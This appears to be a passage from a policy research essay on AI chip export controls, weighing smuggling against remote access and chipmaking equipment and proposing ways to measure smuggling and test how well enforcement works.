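Export controls can only postpone a particular danger, such as a model that helps design a pathogen. Some specialised models never needed many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of the training compute of a model like GPT-4.

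Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that the controls themselves push Chinese companies to innovate, and that spreading AI through the economy now matters as much as building the best model. The first claim is hard to test, because developers everywhere have strong reasons to save compute. But the traces of Blackwells in recent Chinese models suggest that efficiency has not removed the demand for better chips.

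Chinese companies can also get compute without smuggling. Zakaria's estimate for remote access is more than twice his estimate for smuggled chips. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported concern that companies such as Alibaba could legally buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries outside China. BIS maintains that such purchases always needed a licence, but enforcement had been inconsistent. If these routes stayed open, ending smuggling might reduce China's access to compute only slightly.

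The halt in H200 shipments and the November 2026 limits on large rentals have weakened this objection, but the limits may not close the rental route completely. Tang and Tran report concerns that a customer could split one job across about ten clusters, each too small to attract scrutiny.

Grunewald concedes that controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than controls on chips, because one machine can help make chips for years. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best, an advantage that China could erase if it matched American and allied chipmaking.

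Recent production figures give some support to the equipment argument. On paper, Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2025. If all of Huawei's chips have the same weakness in training that Cunningham found in the 910C, the figure falls to about 320,000, below the smuggling estimate. But Huawei's output is growing, and a better factory would raise it every year.

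Research on smuggling can also help enforce the controls on Chinese chipmaking, since Huawei may depend partly on smuggled memory. According to Grunewald and Fist, TSMC was under investigation in 2025 for its role in making chips for Huawei. A researcher who understands how front companies deceive server makers could study how buyers deceive memory suppliers and chip factories.

Strict enforcement could backfire by speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry, but the effect would probably be small because China is already pursuing that goal. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would strengthen its reasons to build a supply chain without American companies. Tang and Tran add that more monitoring may shorten the period in which the US has any influence over Chinese AI. But Beijing has restricted purchases even of H20s and H200s that the US was willing to sell,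 and Huawei's output seems to be limited more by a shortage of memory than by a lack of customers.

Enforcement could also strain relations with transit countries, because the November rule makes honest buyers in Malaysia and Singapore wait for licences. So far, both countries have investigated suspected diversion themselves, and Singapore wanted more American help in the Megaspeed case. But the licence requirement is only two weeks old, so it is too early to know whether this cooperation will last.

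A broader criticism is that researchers may study chips because chips are convenient to study. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-based governance persists because it suits the existing tools of export control, such as thresholds, shipment licences and inspections. This is a fair warning against treating a chip count as a measure of danger, but it does not show that chips are unimportant. If they were, Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers' mark-ups.

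### Where smuggling should rank

For researchers who want to preserve an American lead, smuggling belongs near the top, alongside remote access and chipmaking equipment. Buyers can switch between smuggled, rented and domestic chips, so studying only one source can easily mislead. Tracking new chips should come first for researchers preparing for an international agreement. Smuggling should rank low for those worried about dangerous models that need little compute.

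The most useful work on smuggling is now measuring it. Congressional leaders already accept that smuggling is a serious problem, so another general report on why it matters would achieve less than it might have in 2023.

### Research questions

1. What share of smuggling does anyone detect? Ecologists estimate animal populations by taking two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Researchers could do the same with schemes that journalists and investigators found separately. If journalists found 10, investigators found 8 and both found the same 4, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, of which 14 are known. Journalists often learn about schemes from investigators, however, which would make the detection rate look too high. Large and small schemes would also need separate estimates.

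2. How much smuggling can trade records reveal? Researchers could extend Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese customs figures to Thailand, and to India and Vietnam, which both appear in the shipments that C4ADS traced. They should also compare figures for similar goods that nobody has a reason to smuggle, to see how large a gap ordinary bookkeeping produces. The same method could help find chips going to Russia or Iran, which the US also bars from buying them.

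3. Are exported chips still with their declared owners? Auditors could check a random sample of serial numbers. BIS already requires some preapproved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so a trial could start there, although these are probably among the least suspicious owners. Avellar suggests starting with Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia if BIS asks owners to send in selected chips, with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. Researchers without access to data centres could look for serial numbers in photographs of chips on sale in China and ask Nvidia who bought them.

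4. Can smugglers beat location verification? One team could secretly move some chips and try to disguise their location, while another tried to find them from their replies alone. The trial should count false alarms as well as missed chips. It should also test private fibre links, which could make a distant chip seem closer if the check assumes ordinary network speeds. Sastry and colleagues cite a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions.

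5. Do arrests reduce smuggling or only move it? BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, from a British think tank, expects smuggling networks to adapt. Researchers could compare customs gaps and Chinese chip prices before and after the Singapore charges of February 2025 and the Supermicro charges of March 2026. If smugglers only changed routes, the gap should shrink in one country and grow in another while prices stayed about the same. If less got through, the same chip should become more expensive in China than elsewhere. The November 2026 rule will be harder to study, because it introduced licences for transit countries and limits on remote access at the same time.
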